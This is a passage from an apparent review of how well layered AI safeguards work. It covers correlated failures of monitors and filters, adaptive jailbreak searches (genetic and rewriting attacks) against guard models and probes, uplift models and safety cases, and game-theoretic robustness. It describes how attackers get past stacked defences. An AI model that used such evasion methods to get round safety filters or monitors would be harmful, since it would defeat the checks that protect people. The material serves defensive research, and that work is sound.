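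Two of the monitors each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their misses had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. The rules alone missed 13.4%, slightly more than either monitor. But only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of these monitors, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Adding the rules to that monitor therefore helped more than adding the other monitor, because the rules missed mostly different actions.

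Yang converts these results into an equivalent number of independent layers. Two independent layers that each miss 10.5% of the dangerous actions would together miss 0.105², or about 1.1%. The two monitors missed 5.2%, which is about 0.105 to the power of 1.3, so they count as 1.3 layers. Under a stricter rule that counts a referral to a human reviewer as a miss, any two of the four monitors were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules plus one monitor were worth 1.9 to 2.1. Using monitors from different companies hardly helped, since a pair from OpenAI and DeepSeek was worth 1.3 layers.

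A defence's performance on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to other defences. An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% under the stricter count. But it added nothing to any combination of three monitors, because the monitors already caught almost everything it caught.

These results probably overstate how well the rules work. Their developers had tuned them on one part of the test set and patched them after failures on another. On the remaining part, which covered cloud services and similar systems, the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions. On a set of risky commands from another team, the overlap between rules and monitors was about halfway between none and complete. No attacker adapted to the defences in any of these tests. Yang warns that someone who knows the rules could write an action that matches none of them, in which case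 the second layer would add no protection.

### Three ways to fail together

Once attackers can search for new prompts, it is less clear what it means for two defences to fail together. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) separates three quantities. The first is whether an attacker who works on each defence separately can get the same harmful requests answered, possibly with different prompts. The second is whether two defences fail on the same prompt. This is the one to use in the formula above, because a single attack has to get past every filter in the stack. The third is how often an attacker succeeds against the whole stack.

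The three measures can give completely different results. Suppose one filter blocks every role-play prompt but lets through every request split into harmless-looking pieces, and another does the reverse. An attacker who faces either filter alone can get 100 out of 100 harmful requests answered, so by the first measure the filters share every weakness. But if testers send the same role-play and splitting prompts to both filters, no prompt gets past both, so by the second measure they share none. An attacker who faces both filters would try something else, such as writing the request in code, and might get 30 of the 100 requests answered. A developer could not have worked out this 30% success rate against the stack from the other two results.

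### Seven defences under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities for a stack of seven defences. Two are filters, one for improbable text and one for unusual tokens. Two are probes, which read the model's activations at an early and a middle stage of processing. The fifth is a guard model, a separate language model that checks both the prompt and the reply. The sixth adds instructions that encourage the model to refuse. The seventh, like SmoothLLM, takes a majority vote over randomly altered copies of the prompt.

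The researchers used 100 harmful requests and two small open models from 2023, Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B, which are far weaker than current commercial models. They searched for jailbreaks with two kinds of attack and ran each search three times. A *genetic search* repeatedly recombines sentences that frame the request and keeps the versions that work best. The other attack uses a language model that reads the target's reply and rewrites its own prompt. Both attacks adapted to each defence. The genetic search tried a median of 720 prompts per request, and the rewriting attack tried 24.

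The table shows results for Vicuna with one defence in place at a time. The last column gives the share of 100 harmless requests that went unanswered. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Genetic search succeeds | Rewriting attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 22 | 8 |
| Improbable-text filter | 72 | 24 | 8 |
| Unusual-token filter | 74 | 24 | 8 |
| Early probe | 75 | 21 | 15 |
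| Middle probe | 73 | 21 | 26 |
| Refusal instructions | 75 | 7 | 39 |
| Altered copies | 65 | 19 | 20 |
| Guard model | 3 | 19 | 26 |

Against the genetic search, five of the seven defences made no measurable difference, and the altered-copies defence helped a little. The guard model cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. A developer who had tested only this attack would have kept the guard and perhaps dropped everything else.

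But the guard let through 19% of the rewriting attacks, compared with 22% that succeeded with no defence. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that it recognised the genetic search's framing sentences as a jailbreak attempt, whereas the rewritten requests looked harmless. Their claim that the guard is still useful because it stopped 81% of rewriting attacks overstates its benefit, since 78% failed without it. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the guard, because searches against a defence had a head start from the prompts that the undefended search had ended with. Still, these figures give little evidence that the guard did much against rewriting attacks.

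### The correlation with no defence present

When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the seven defences separately with the genetic search, the defences seemed to share many weaknesses. For the 15 of 21 possible pairs that didn't include the guard, the correlation between successful attacks ranged from 0.49 to 0.65.

To interpret those numbers, the researchers compared three runs of the same search against Vicuna with no defence. The correlation between runs averaged 0.62. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, so separate runs tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. A weakness shared by two defences can't explain this correlation, because there were no defences.

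None of the 21 pairs had a correlation clearly above the control's 0.62. The largest exceeded it by 0.03, while the three estimates behind the 0.62 differed from each other by up to 0.09. The rewriting attack led to the same conclusion, though its control was lower, at 0.30. In the genetic search, pairs that included the guard had much lower correlations, from 0.01 to 0.11, but this doesn't show that the guard complemented the other defences, because it let through so little that its correlation with the improbable-text filter could not have been higher than about 0.11.

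The defences did not fail independently, since their failures had a correlation of 0.62. The control shows only that the experiment gives no reason to attribute this correlation to the particular pairing of defences. By one estimate, differences in difficulty between requests explained 71% of the average correlation on Vicuna. They explained 34% on Llama 2, but the undefended attack succeeded only 15% of the time on that model, and the control varied too much between runs to be useful.

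This is also a weak test of whether combining different kinds of defence helps, because most of the defences blocked almost nothing during the genetic search. Two defences that do nothing will be about as correlated as two runs against the undefended model, however different their designs are.

Two defences can have highly correlated results without detecting the same attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same 800 attack prompts to every defence. Results for the improbable-text filter and the early probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts, so both passed on the model's own replies. A defence can also block many prompts yet add little protection. On Llama 2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800, but attacks succeeded on nearly the same prompts with and without it, because most of those it blocked would have failed anyway.

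### Attacking the whole stack

The full stack on Vicuna let through 2.3% of attacks from the genetic search. The guard alone let through 3.0%, so the other six defences added too little to detect. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore attacked a stack without the guard, and it let through 57%. The best of those six defences let through 65% alone, so stacking helped a little. The predicted rate would have been 14% if calculated by multiplying the attack's success rates against each of the six.

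A more careful prediction, which counts only the requests on which the attacker beat all six defences separately, gave 47%, ten points too low. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this kind of gap to interactions between the stacked defences, but luck probably explains a good part of it. A search sometimes fails on a request where it could have succeeded, and the prediction counts a request as safe if any one of the six searches failed. By the correlation formula, two runs against the undefended model, each with a 74% success rate, would both succeed on only 67% of requests. The prediction for the stack of improbable-text and unusual-token filters was also too low, at 65% against a measured 72%, even though the two filters blocked practically nothing. Developers who combine results from separate attacks will therefore tend to overrate a stack even when its defences don't interact.

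The defences do interact to cause more false refusals. Of the 100 harmless requests, 60 were refused by at least one of the seven defences used alone, so a developer would expect the stack to refuse 60%. It refused 83%, including 23 requests that no single defence had refused. It also refused 398 of another 400 harmless prompts, chosen because models often refuse them by mistake. Luck in a search can't explain these results, because these tests involved no search. Two of the defences change how the model produces its reply, one by adding instructions and the other by altering the prompt, and together they cause refusals that neither causes alone.

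The full stack was therefore a poor choice against the genetic search. Adding six more defences to the guard raised the share of harmless requests refused from 26% to 83%, with no detectable reduction in successful attacks.

### The case for layering

Most advice still favours layering defences. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes a diagram in the International AI Safety Report that compares defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice can cover. Timm and colleagues recommend screening prompts, replies and the model's reasoning, and compare this to designing a plane that can land safely after one engine fails.

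The two commercial models that resisted every attack in the tests reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* both come from companies that have worked on layered defences for more than a year. Anthropic introduced its filters with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent with several layers of defence that July. The announcement calls layered defence a proven path for other developers.

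The results suggest that sustained investment works, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from having several layers, because nobody removed a layer from those systems to see what would happen. The two companies may also have better refusal training, stronger individual filters or more staff working on the problem. Grok and Gemini, which FAR.AI broke easily, have filters too.

The comparison with planes is also weak because an attacker can search for a prompt that beats every filter, whereas engines don't fail because someone has searched for conditions that would stop them both. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) attacked whole pipelines of defences in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* and showed that such searches can succeed.

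A second defence helps even when its failures are correlated with those of the first, as long as it stops some attacks that the first misses. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their failures have a correlation of 0.5, adding the second cuts the share of attacks that get through from 10% to 5.5%. The gain disappears only when the second filter misses everything that the first one misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes this point about ten safety techniques, which protect no better than one when their failures are perfectly correlated.

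The gain shrinks further if the attacker can keep trying. If an attacker makes 50 independent attempts, one filter that misses 10% of attacks gives them a 99% chance of at least one success. Adding a second such filter would reduce this to 39% if the two filters' failures were unrelated, but only to 94% if their failures had a correlation of 0.5. A partly redundant second filter therefore helps much less against a persistent attacker than against one who tries once, unless the developer also limits the number of attempts.

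*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* concludes that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different ways from the others to a more reliable one that fails in the same ways. The formula supports this. If the first filter misses 10% of attacks, adding a second that independently misses 50% lets 5% through. Adding one that misses only 10%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first filter's, lets 5.5% through.

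Alotaibi and Ahmed's table also illustrates why a layer that adds nothing against one attack may be worth keeping for another. The guard model was the best defence against the genetic search but poor against the rewriting attack. The refusal instructions were useless against the genetic search but cut the rewriting attack's success from 22% to 7%. An attacker who can choose between the two attacks would succeed 19% of the time against the guard alone and 75% against the instructions alone. If the two defences together did only as well as the better one against each attack, that attacker would succeed 7% of the time. Alotaibi and Ahmed don't report testing the pair against both attacks, and it would refuse a lot of harmless requests.

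Some evidence from a commercial developer supports this. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with an external filter's scores than two external filters' scores did with each other, although all were trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with a filter gave a much lower attack success rate than either did alone, while combining two filters helped only modestly. A developer needs this kind of comparison, run with adaptive attacks, before adding another layer.

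## Estimating how far a defence reduces real misuse

A stack of defences that cuts an attack success rate from 40% to 4% might prevent a great deal of harm or almost none, depending on how many people will try to misuse the model, how long they will keep trying, and how likely they are to succeed without its help.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) combines these in an "uplift model". *Uplift* is the extra harm that people cause because an AI system helps them. The paper imagines an AI assistant that could help amateurs cause a large-scale disaster. The paper assumes that attackers have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and it counts an attempt only if the attacker spends more than two weeks on it.

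### From red-team hours to harm

The model starts with a test of the defence. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that cover the stages of an attack. Red-team members try to get them answered, using any wording they like. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the undefended AI's answer). Each member's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent getting around the defence. The developer combines these curves and extends them beyond the end of the test.

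Experts estimate the other inputs, partly from tests of what the undefended model can do:

- a, the number of attempts per year
- D, the average damage from a successful attempt
- f(t), the distribution of how long attackers persist
- p(t), the chance of success for an attacker who spends a total time t, estimated once without the assistant and once with an undefended version of it.

The expected harm per year is then

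risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where the integral is the average chance of success over attackers who persist for different lengths of time.

A defence lowers this average by using up attackers' time. Suppose an attacker makes Q requests a day to an undefended model, so that r requests take r/Q days. If getting around the defence for those requests takes another E(r) days, the attacker needs r/Q + E(r) days to make the same progress:

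p_defended(r/Q + E(r)) = p_undefended(r/Q)

The uplift is the risk with the defended assistant minus the risk without the assistant. (The paper's printed formula for the risk without it uses the curve for the undefended assistant, which must be a misprint.)

### An invented example

Suppose there are 100 would-be attackers, and a defence costs each of them two months.

| Attackers | Persist for | Chance of success without AI | With undefended AI | With defended AI |
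|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 month | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 30 | 3 months | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 12 months | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| **Expected successes** | | **0.33** | **0.86** | **0.43** |

Attackers who persist for one month give up before they get any help. Those who persist for three months have one useful month left, so their chance falls to the 0.1% that one month with the undefended AI would give them. Those who persist for a year still have ten useful months.

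The undefended AI adds 0.53 expected successes (0.86 − 0.33) and the defended AI adds 0.10, so the defence removes about 81% of the added risk. Most of that benefit comes from the three-month group, who have time to succeed with the AI's help, but not if they lose two months. All of the remaining 0.10 comes from the ten people who persist for a year.

The 81% doesn't depend on the number of attackers or the damage per success, because both multiply every term, so it is easier to justify than an estimate in deaths or dollars. But a developer who has promised to keep risk below a fixed level needs that estimate too.

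The effect also depends on whether the defence delays attackers once or slows every request. An attacker might spend two months finding a universal jailbreak and then face no further delay. If the defence instead doubled the time needed for every request, the 12-month group would get only six months' worth of work done. Defences that slow every request can therefore do more against persistent attackers than defences that fall to one jailbreak.

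The formula can also go wrong when a defence is very strong. If the defence took up three months of an attacker's time, the formula would put the three-month group's chance at zero, below the 0.1% they have without AI. In reality, they would ignore the assistant and work without it. A developer should therefore not let anyone's chance fall below its level without AI, or the model will overstate how much harm the defence prevents.

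### Adding account bans and repairs

If the developer kept banning its testers, they would spend less time looking for jailbreaks and the results would be erratic. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest testing bans separately. In the main test, the system tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. To set the penalty, another red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the developer's identity checks. Experts then adjust that figure to account for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

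Suppose a tester spends 250 hours getting around the filters and would have been banned ten times. If each new account takes seven hours, the total is 320 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work, and bans account for about a fifth of that time.

The test also needs an adjustment for rapid repair. The paper's hypothetical developer retrains its model and filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. A real attacker might be able to use only a few answers a day, and so get little from a jailbreak before it stops working. A tester with the same jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests in an afternoon, which would make the defence look worse than it is. In the test, the developer therefore makes repairs every 24 hours or after every three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first.

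Experts in the example think a novice could use three answers in a day. Adjusting for this may overstate the defence's effect, since an attacker who finds a jailbreak could collect months' worth of answers at once and read them later. The adjustment is reasonable only if attackers can't predict what they will need to ask.

When testers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer has few chances to test repairs. The paper suggests making several variations of each jailbreak and giving them to different testers, so that each discovery provides more cases.

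### Updating the estimate after release

A defence can weaken after release because many more people look for flaws in it and share what they find. Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep searching for months, track new jailbreaks online and buy them on black markets with a novice's budget. A bounty programme can add outside testers. New results change the curve of time spent and therefore the risk estimate. If the estimate is on course to exceed the developer's limit, the developer has a month to repair the defence or restrict access.

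To check whether a month is soon enough, they simulate a population of attackers who start at random times and keep trying for different lengths of time. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak appears and the defence completely stops working. From then on, attackers progress as fast as they would with an undefended model, starting from the chance of success they have already reached. Averaged over many runs, the risk takes three months to cross the limit, because attackers need time to use the help.

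The three-month figure depends on illustrative settings and on the assumption that the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, though a widely shared one might well do so. The paper also accepts that a month would be too slow for harms that need only a few days of AI help, and leaves that problem open.

### Safety cases

All of this helps build a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The main claim is that the expected harm the assistant adds is below a set limit. This depends on narrower claims, including that the tests don't overstate how well the defence works, that the estimated risk a month ahead is below the limit, and that the developer will act in time.

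The AI Security Institute recommends five steps for evaluating defences against misuse, and the safety case follows them. The developer states what the defences must achieve, lists the defences, gathers evidence on whether they are sufficient, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The Institute wants outsiders to gather or review some of the evidence.

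Several researchers at the AI Security Institute worked on the safety case. The Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* is intended to let developers set thresholds for how well a defence must perform, so that test results can determine whether to release a model. The Institute calls this only one path. A developer could instead argue that its model isn't capable enough to add much risk, or help society withstand misuse, for example by securing critical infrastructure.

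A safety case also makes it easy to see where the evidence is weak. In this one, "expert assessment" is the only evidence for several important claims, including that the requests are representative and that the model's assumptions are cautious.

### How much the answer depends on guesses

Estimates of how long attackers persist are probably the hardest to justify. In the invented example, suppose 20 people rather than 10 persist for a year, and 50 rather than 60 give up after a month. The remaining risk doubles from 0.10 to 0.20, and the share of risk that the defence removes falls from 81% to 72%. The model also assumes that a defence doesn't change how long people are willing to try, but real attackers might decide how much effort to make based on how likely they are to succeed.

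Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they handle the uncertainty mainly by choosing cautious values. This takes care because uplift is attackers' chance of success with AI minus their chance without it. The cautious choice is a high value for the first and a low value for the second, since overestimating attackers' chance without AI makes the AI look safer. If the 12-month group's chance without AI were 3.5% instead of 3%, the remaining uplift in the example would be half as large.

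Cautious values suit deciding whether to release a model, but they can mislead a developer deciding how much to spend on a defence. For example, doubling the assumed number of attackers doubles the estimated harm the defence prevents. The paper also warns that evaluations can be so cautious that they raise false alarms and burden companies for no reason.

Another problem is that red teams stand in for real attackers. The paper proposes hiring testers for their skill, paying them for success, replacing those who do poorly and excluding anyone with shares in the company. The testers could also choose the easiest requests first, which a real attacker usually couldn't. These are sensible precautions, but a skilled group can still miss a jailbreak that one of a million users finds and posts online.

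Getting past a defence may also take very little time compared with the whole misuse attempt. UK government experts needed about seven hours to jailbreak one model, and a defence that delayed attackers by only seven hours would prevent almost none of the 0.53 added successes in the example. Against patient attackers, a defence's benefit may therefore depend mainly on how quickly the developer finds and fixes jailbreaks.

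The choice of test requests is another weak point. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues that tests with openly harmful requests miss misuse spread over many sessions, where each request looks harmless. The red team in the uplift model may split up requests, which partly addresses this problem. But it can only measure how hard the requests on its list are to complete, and an attacker may have another route to the same harm. Clymer and colleagues accept that their approach is difficult when there are many routes, and suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless uses. If attackers can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with the rest.

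### Attackers who use another model

Attackers could "shop around" for a model that is easier to break, as Timm and colleagues warn, and this changes what the uplift figure means.

Suppose the attackers in the example can also use a weaker, undefended model, which gives the three groups chances of 0.05%, 0.5% and 4%. If every attacker uses whichever model gives them the best chance, the expected number of successes is 0.58 when the stronger model is defended and 0.86 when it isn't. The defence then prevents 0.28 successes instead of 0.43. Yet the defended model adds no risk, because attackers would have had 0.58 expected successes with the weaker model alone. A low uplift figure can therefore mean that the defence works or that attackers have a good alternative.

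The weaker model won't always be good enough. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* reports that attackers who split up their tasks did better with strong models trained to refuse than with a small, unsafe one.

A defence may be useful even when determined attackers can remove it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the release of an AI system that anyone can download. In this model, sophisticated users remove the system's defences, but the defences still deter some opportunistic users. They do more good than harm if that benefit outweighs the inconvenience to people who use the system for protection, along with other lost benefits. The uplift model omits this comparison because it includes harm by attackers but not the benefits lost by refusing honest users.

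### Other models of AI misuse

Most other quantitative models estimate how much AI could help attackers but cover defences in less detail. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the nonprofit SaferAI, models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. It breaks the chance of success down by step, and the attacker must complete every step.

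Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change these numbers for ransomware attacks on small companies. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly picked an expert, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values. This gives a range of possible totals instead of a single figure.

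For the other eight kinds of attack, a language model simulated the experts. This is a serious weakness, because on the ransomware attacks the human experts' estimates of the added risk could be more than ten times the simulated ones. The simulated estimates also implied that current AI *reduced* the harm from espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's overly narrow ranges, and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

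They assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, because even leading models remained vulnerable to jailbreaks. They suggest that a later version could multiply the risk by the chance that an attacker gets past the defences. This would be simpler than the uplift model, but one number can't show that a defence stops casual attackers but barely slows persistent ones. In the invented example, the right multiplier is 0.19 for the original population, but 0.28 when twice as many people persist for a year.

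*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies its estimate of harm from cyberattacks by a factor for attackers' effective access to the model. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through its developer's service, lower when the developer restricts access, and possibly higher when anyone can download the model. The paper estimates that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, restrictions and defences would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of its public level.

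The 1.5% is a useful target, but nobody has shown that any existing defence meets it. The multipliers are the researchers' guesses, and they scaled the whole calculation to an estimate of $500 billion a year in global cybercrime damage (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). The added harm would be about $14 billion at the bottom of that range and $136 billion at the top. These figures leave out AI's benefits to people defending against cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues want auditors to replace the guesses with measurements of how often people evade identity checks and monitoring, jailbreak the AI model, or take over other people's accounts.

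Biological risk is harder to model because there have been so few attacks. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models attackers as individuals or very small groups, sorted by scientific training. The model multiplies the number of people at each level of training by the shares who could make a virus, would try and would avoid being stopped, then estimates the chance of an epidemic and the damage it would do. If AI gave substantial help with laboratory work and planning, the estimated yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, assuming no new defences. The 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%. Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records, gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%.

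In a survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, then fell to 0.4% if AI companies added measures against jailbreaks and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures together would remove about 89% of the added risk, but the figures don't separate the effect of the AI companies' measures from that of screening.

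Experts disagree more about defences against cyberattacks. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models programs that spread between computers and destroy data. In a small survey, the median estimate of the chance that at least one attack would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 was roughly three times as high if the necessary AI capability became widely available. But respondents disagreed about which defences or release restrictions would reduce the risk most.

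A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubts that people learn much from multiplying expert guesses. The commenter thinks the answer here comes mostly from those guesses, whereas in models of nuclear accidents far more of it comes from the model itself. This is a fair criticism of the overall totals, but splitting an estimate into parts does show where experts disagree. The uplift model also has an advantage over the others, because a developer can measure the time needed to get past a defence.

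### Checks against real incidents

These researchers used past attacks and crime figures to estimate risk without AI, but none of them reports checking their estimates of the harm AI adds against real incidents. For epidemics, such a check would take far too long, because ten years without an attack would hardly help distinguish a yearly risk of 0.15% from one of 1%. The chance of ten such years would be 98.5% at the lower risk and 90% at the higher.

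Researchers can check some of the inputs sooner. Most participants in the epidemic survey expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts with the results of a randomised trial of whether language models improved people's laboratory skills. Forecasters with strong records were more accurate than biosecurity and virology experts, which is a good reason not to rely on subject experts alone, although the trial measured skills rather than attacks. Most participants then slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak.

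Cybercrime is common enough to allow better checks of expert estimates against real attacks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), by Anthropic researchers, sorts a year of real AI-assisted attacks using the same list of steps as Murray and colleagues. Someone could compare the steps where attackers used AI with those where experts expected it to help most. The results already challenge the idea that technical sophistication shows how dangerous an attacker is, which matters for models that group attackers by skill.

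A developer's records contain only the misuse it detects. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that many incidents leave no visible sign of AI help, so the true number of AI-assisted attacks is probably higher than any company can show. People who gave up because of a defence are even harder to count. Developers could at least record how long users keep trying after a filter first blocks them, and how many return under new accounts. Some users would switch to another model and appear to have given up, but the records would still improve on expert guesses about how long attackers persist.

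## Zero-sum games and the worst case

Estimates of real misuse depend on guesses about how attackers will behave. A defender can avoid some of that guesswork by assuming that attackers will do whatever hurts the defender most, which makes the contest a zero-sum game. Few real attackers think this way, but the assumption is useful because a defence that keeps losses below some level against the most harmful attacker also does so against attackers with other aims. *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats using Game-Theory* (2022) adds the condition that attackers must stick to the actions in the model, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attack that nobody thought to include.

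### Spam filters and spammers

Some of the first work of this kind in machine learning was on spam. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) started with a standard filter that scores each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate email, and blocks a message if its total score is too high. A spammer can lower the total by adding innocent words. In one of their tests, each added word cost the spammer one unit and each spam message that got through earned 20. The spammer looked for the lowest-cost disguise that worked and used it if it cost less than 20. Because changing a message has a cost for the spammer, the game is not strictly zero-sum.

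Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that anticipates this. For each incoming message, it calculates which spam messages the spammer would have disguised to look like that one, and raises the estimated probability of spam accordingly. They tested both filters on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. The standard filter missed 94 of the spam messages when the spammer left them unchanged. When the spammer added words, it missed all 481, while the new filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate email. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms, the new filter missed 164 and the standard filter missed 408.

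The new filter is fragile, however, because it is a best response to one particular spammer. By its formula, a message that looks like obvious spam is probably legitimate if a spammer could easily have disguised it, because the spammer it was designed for would have done so. A spammer who stopped disguising messages would therefore get through. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the two sides never reached an equilibrium. Words that the spammer added in one round became suspicious, so the spammer dropped them, and they soon looked innocent again.

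The spammer in this game also knows exactly how the filter works. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called this assumption unrealistic and studied how attackers could learn enough about a filter to get past it.

### Training against the worst attack

Instead of responding to the last attack, a defender can prepare for the strongest one that the threat model allows. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as a min-max problem for image classifiers:

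min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, and L measures the classifier's error. The attacker sees the classifier and chooses a change to the picture, δ, from the allowed set S to maximise the error. The defender chooses the classifier's parameters, θ, to minimise the average error, E, given that the attacker will do this. The attacker's choice is the inner problem and the defender's is the outer one.

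Adversarial training alternates between attacking the current classifier and adjusting its parameters to resist the attack. Mądry and colleagues use an attack that follows the gradient in many small steps and moves the image back into the allowed set whenever a step takes it outside.

If the inner maximum is small enough, no allowed change can fool the classifier. But for a large classifier, a program can usually only search for the worst change, and the change it finds, δ′, may not be the worst:

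L(θ, x + δ′, y) ≤ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

A poor search therefore makes the classifier look safer than it is. In training, the classifier learns to resist only the attacks the search finds, and a test that uses the same search then gives it a high score. When Mądry and colleagues trained classifiers against an attack that takes one large step, the classifiers learned to handle the pictures that attack produced but had no resistance to the attack with many small steps.

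The search also affects the measured accuracy of a well-trained classifier. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the paper's classifier was right 56% of the time under the one-step attack and 46% under a 20-step attack. The 2017 version of the paper describes a guarantee "against any adversary", which the published abstract narrows to "a well-defined class of adversaries". The narrower wording is correct because the formula covers only changes in S.

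### What a defender gains by randomising

In the min-max formula, the defender commits to one classifier and the attacker sees it. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) studies a similar game in which the attacker pays a small penalty for changing pictures. It proves that no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. The attacker pushes pictures just across the boundary between two labels. The defender's best response is to relabel the strip where those pictures land, but this moves the boundary, so the attacker has to change the attack.

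Any equilibrium of that game must therefore involve chance. For the game without such costs, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) prove in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* that, under mild conditions, at least an approximate equilibrium exists when both sides can randomise. In an approximate equilibrium, neither side can gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy.

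A small example from Pinot and colleagues shows how randomising helps. An attacker can fool an ordinary classifier on eight pictures. Adversarial training protects five of them but exposes four others, which leaves seven. Suppose the defender instead runs the ordinary classifier half the time and, the other half, a second classifier that corrects for the original attack. Two of the eight attacks still always work, six work half the time, and three new ones also work half the time:

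2 + 6 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 6.5

The average falls because many changes fool only one of the two classifiers, and the attacker must pick a change without knowing which classifier will run. Random choice can also help filters that block anything above a threshold. An attacker who knows the threshold can stay just below it, and *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) finds that the best defence in this kind of game chooses among thresholds at random.

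The experimental evidence for randomising image classifiers was less solid. Pinot and colleagues reported that a random mix of two classifiers classified 55% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained one. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, rebuilt the defence and tested it with a better attack. On one type of network, the mix's accuracy was 61.1% under the older kind of attack but only 40.7% under theirs. The single classifier's accuracy was 45.7%, so randomising had lowered accuracy.

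The older attack tried to raise the average error of the two classifiers, which is roughly like attacking a blend of them that the defender never runs. The change that most damages the blend may fool neither classifier, while a change aimed at one of them succeeds whenever that one runs. Randomising had appeared to help because the older attack was bad at solving the inner problem of finding the most damaging change. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) reports a similar drop for the same defence, from 60.7% to 37.4%, with a different attack.

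These results don't refute the theorem by Pinot and colleagues, which assumes that the second classifier is an exact best response, because training produces only an approximation. But theory also gives a reason to expect only limited gains from randomising. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) shows that when there are only two labels, for any random classifier there is a fixed one that does at least as well. That fixed classifier may not be one of those the defender was mixing, so randomising is most useful to a defender who has only a few defences to choose from, as in the two-filter example. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) has since proposed a better way to train such mixes.

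Randomising also works badly if attackers can retry and the defender makes a new random choice each time. Choosing once per user would help, but an attacker could get a new random choice by opening another account.

### A game of combined techniques

*A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the zero-sum approach to jailbreaks. Each attacker has an intent, meaning the harmful thing they want help with, and hides it behind a combination of k techniques, such as role-play. The defender knows how likely each intent is and divides a total budget c among all pairs of an intent and a combination. Allocating an amount r of up to 1 to a pair stops that attack with probability r. The attacker then uses the least protected combination for their intent.

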